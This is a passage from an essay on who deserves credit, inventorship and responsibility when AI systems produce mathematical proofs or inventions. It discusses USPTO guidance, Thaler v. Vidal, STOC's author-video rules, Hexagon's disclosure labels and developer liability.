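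When a paper appears under a company's name, individuals are also under less pressure to get it right. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of some of the October manuscripts, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal proof "could have issues". Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, says the manuscripts contain "tremendous ideas" but are atrociously written, and objects to how they credit earlier work. Someone who expected to lecture on one of these papers would probably have fixed some of its problems.

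Mathematicians have started to build sites where readers can check AI-generated results. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes one where readers can discuss, correct and eventually validate them. MathHelm (2026), a forum with a similar purpose, opened in November after OpenAI's release. Trombetti points out that the person behind such a result may have chosen the problem, written hundreds of prompts and selected the final argument, while the model generated the mathematics.

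### Patents and the idea in the inventor's mind

A patent application has to name an inventor, so patent law has to settle whether an AI system can be one. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this by filing US applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against him. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court took this to mean a human being. It left open whether a person can patent an invention made with AI's help.

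The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) tried to answer that in February 2024 by borrowing a test for joint inventors. As Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains, each inventor had to meet three conditions:

1. contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to its reduction to practice, which means making it work;
2. contribute something that isn't insignificant compared with the whole invention;
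3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art.

The Office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. The replacement, announced in the USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), describes AI systems as "tools used by human inventors". It also compares AI to "laboratory equipment", as quoted in Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025). It applies one standard, conception, to all inventions. Knobbe Martens' *Life Science Considerations on the USPTO’s New Guidelines for AI-Assisted Inventorship* defines conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". An applicant who has named an AI system as inventor abroad still can't name it in the United States, according to Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*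 (2025).

Suppose a laboratory asks a model which existing drug might treat a rare disease. The model names a drug and a dose, and explains why they should work. A chemist tests the suggestion, finds that it works, and wants to patent this use of the drug.

If a colleague had sent the same suggestion in a memo, the colleague would be the inventor. Testing someone else's complete idea doesn't normally make a person an inventor. In a 1994 case about AZT, the first approved HIV drug, a company's scientists had thought of using it against the virus, and government scientists then showed that it worked in infected human cells. The court held that the government scientists were not joint inventors on most of the patents. By that standard, the chemist isn't an inventor. The model can't be one either, so nobody can validly patent the idea.

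A biologist who notices something through a microscope doesn't share the credit with the microscope, because the idea forms when the biologist interprets the image. If a model is like a microscope, a chemist who reads its output conceives the invention at that moment. But unlike a microscope, a model can produce a sentence that names a drug, a dose and a disease. Treating the two alike means assuming that the sentence wasn't an idea until a person read it, which is a stronger claim than saying that its parts came from people.

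The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so it would probably not question an application in the chemist's name. The problem would arise if a competitor challenged the patent in court and obtained the chemist's conversation with the model. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends documenting the human contribution. That would help a chemist who found that the suggested dose failed and devised a better one, since the better dose is a human idea. If the chemist changed nothing, an honest record would be evidence against the patent.

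The withdrawn test at least made applicants compare a person's contribution with the whole invention. Under the new guidance, the Office doesn't ask how much the tool contributed. AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property, sees much in common between this guidance and its own resolution. It says in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* that an invention shouldn't lose protection merely because AI contributed to it. That's reasonable when a person also contributed, but it doesn't help with an invention whose main idea came from the model.

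### Signing without understanding

A signature used to be good evidence that somebody had checked the work. A mathematician who spent a year finding a proof had usually gone over it many times, and could hardly have found it without understanding it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 survey replies, says one of the discipline's most important norms is that authors understand the argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. People can now use AI to produce arguments that they can't understand, verify or take full responsibility for.

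If it takes 100 hours to understand a proof well enough to take responsibility for it, a person who works 2,000 hours a year can take responsibility for 20 proofs. One copy of a model that finishes a proof every three hours, the typical time for OpenAI's October results, produces about 2,900 a year. The person can sign all of them, but for more than 99 per cent the signature means only that they have agreed to take the blame. Readers who assume the signer checked these proofs will trust them too much, and the signer will be blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing.

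Some versions of the tool view could make this worse. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit the author with the rest, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts or "assuming mathematical responsibility". For the spanning tree result, where the model supplied the main ideas, little would remain beyond the choice of problem and the responsibility. If accepting responsibility earns credit by itself, people have a reason to sign things they don't understand, so Guo's rule works only if accepting responsibility includes learning the argument.

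Punishing careless authors helps a little. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, reports that the preprint server arXiv will ban authors for a year if there's "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. After the ban, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted. A made-up reference might count as such evidence, but a subtle gap in a proof probably wouldn't, because careful authors miss such gaps too.

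### Videos and labels

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for its 2027 meeting. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers observe that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. They don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. They let authors use AI if they disclose it, but they have added several rules:

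- Every listed author must be human and is responsible for the submission.
- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- The organisers publish all submissions with the authors' names.
- At least one author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes and explain the results and the main ideas of the proofs.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

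These rules test whether the authors understand the paper, regardless of who had the idea. Someone who got a proof from a model can satisfy them by learning it, which is roughly what the organisers want. But authors may also use AI to organise the talk, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step is true, so someone who doesn't understand the proof might pass by performing a good script well. Understanding would be harder to fake in ten minutes of live questions, but the committee would need time for them. The STOC submission list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers thought reasonable to expect. Watching a 25-minute video for each would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

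Hexagon, a new repository for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the byline "Contributed by", which doesn't claim that the person had the idea. The contributor must also use labels, such as "Human understanding: all parts", to disclose how much of the text AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand. Hexagon's rules separate the parts of Holmes's bundle more clearly than the other rules here, and they allow a person to publish something useful without pretending to have mastered it.

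The labels depend on honesty, since Hexagon doesn't peer-review submissions. Johannes Schmitt, another member of the Leiden working group, told Quanta Magazine that some authors already hide their use of AI. He mentioned long, technical manuscripts outside the author's field that show the usual signs of bad AI writing. Still, disclosure is spreading quickly. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share was only 4 per cent in April 2026. In August, 6 per cent of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI. Some of this increase may come from authors becoming more open. Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) calls for journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure compulsory, and lists the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol did for that essay, including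 searching for legal precedents and recalling forgotten words.

FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces that authors may now use AI to create content but must disclose substantive uses, including generating ideas. AI systems still can't be authors, and people remain fully responsible. The organisers therefore expect some ideas to come from a model but still hold a person responsible for them.

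### Does responsibility need the recombination claim?

The best argument for the tool view is that somebody has to be responsible for an output, no matter who had the idea. If a result is wrong or does harm, someone must correct it, compensate the people it hurt and prevent a repeat. A model can't pay damages or lose its job. If people could blame the model, they would also have less reason to check its work before using it.

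This argument doesn't depend on the recombination claim. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees do in the course of their work, including through mistakes no one had made before, and the justification for that rule doesn't require the employee's ideas to have come from the employer. But the rules on credit and patents do assume that a person supplied whatever was new, and that assumption fails for the unit distance proof and the chemist's drug.

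Making a person responsible for a risk does little good unless that person can do something about it. A factory owner who knows nothing about boilers can hire an inspector. Alpöge could vouch for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he didn't fully understand, because Lean had checked it. A manager asked to approve a model's plan for running a power grid may have neither a readable explanation nor a reliable test. A responsible manager would refuse the plan until someone can check it.

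The manager may also be the wrong person to hold solely responsible. The developer knows more about how the model fails, can change the model, and usually has more money to pay for damage. The Leiden Declaration leaves the developer out by making human authors exclusively responsible for errors in published mathematics. Manufacturers of ordinary tools are often liable when a defect injures someone, so calling AI a tool is, if anything, a reason to hold developers responsible too.
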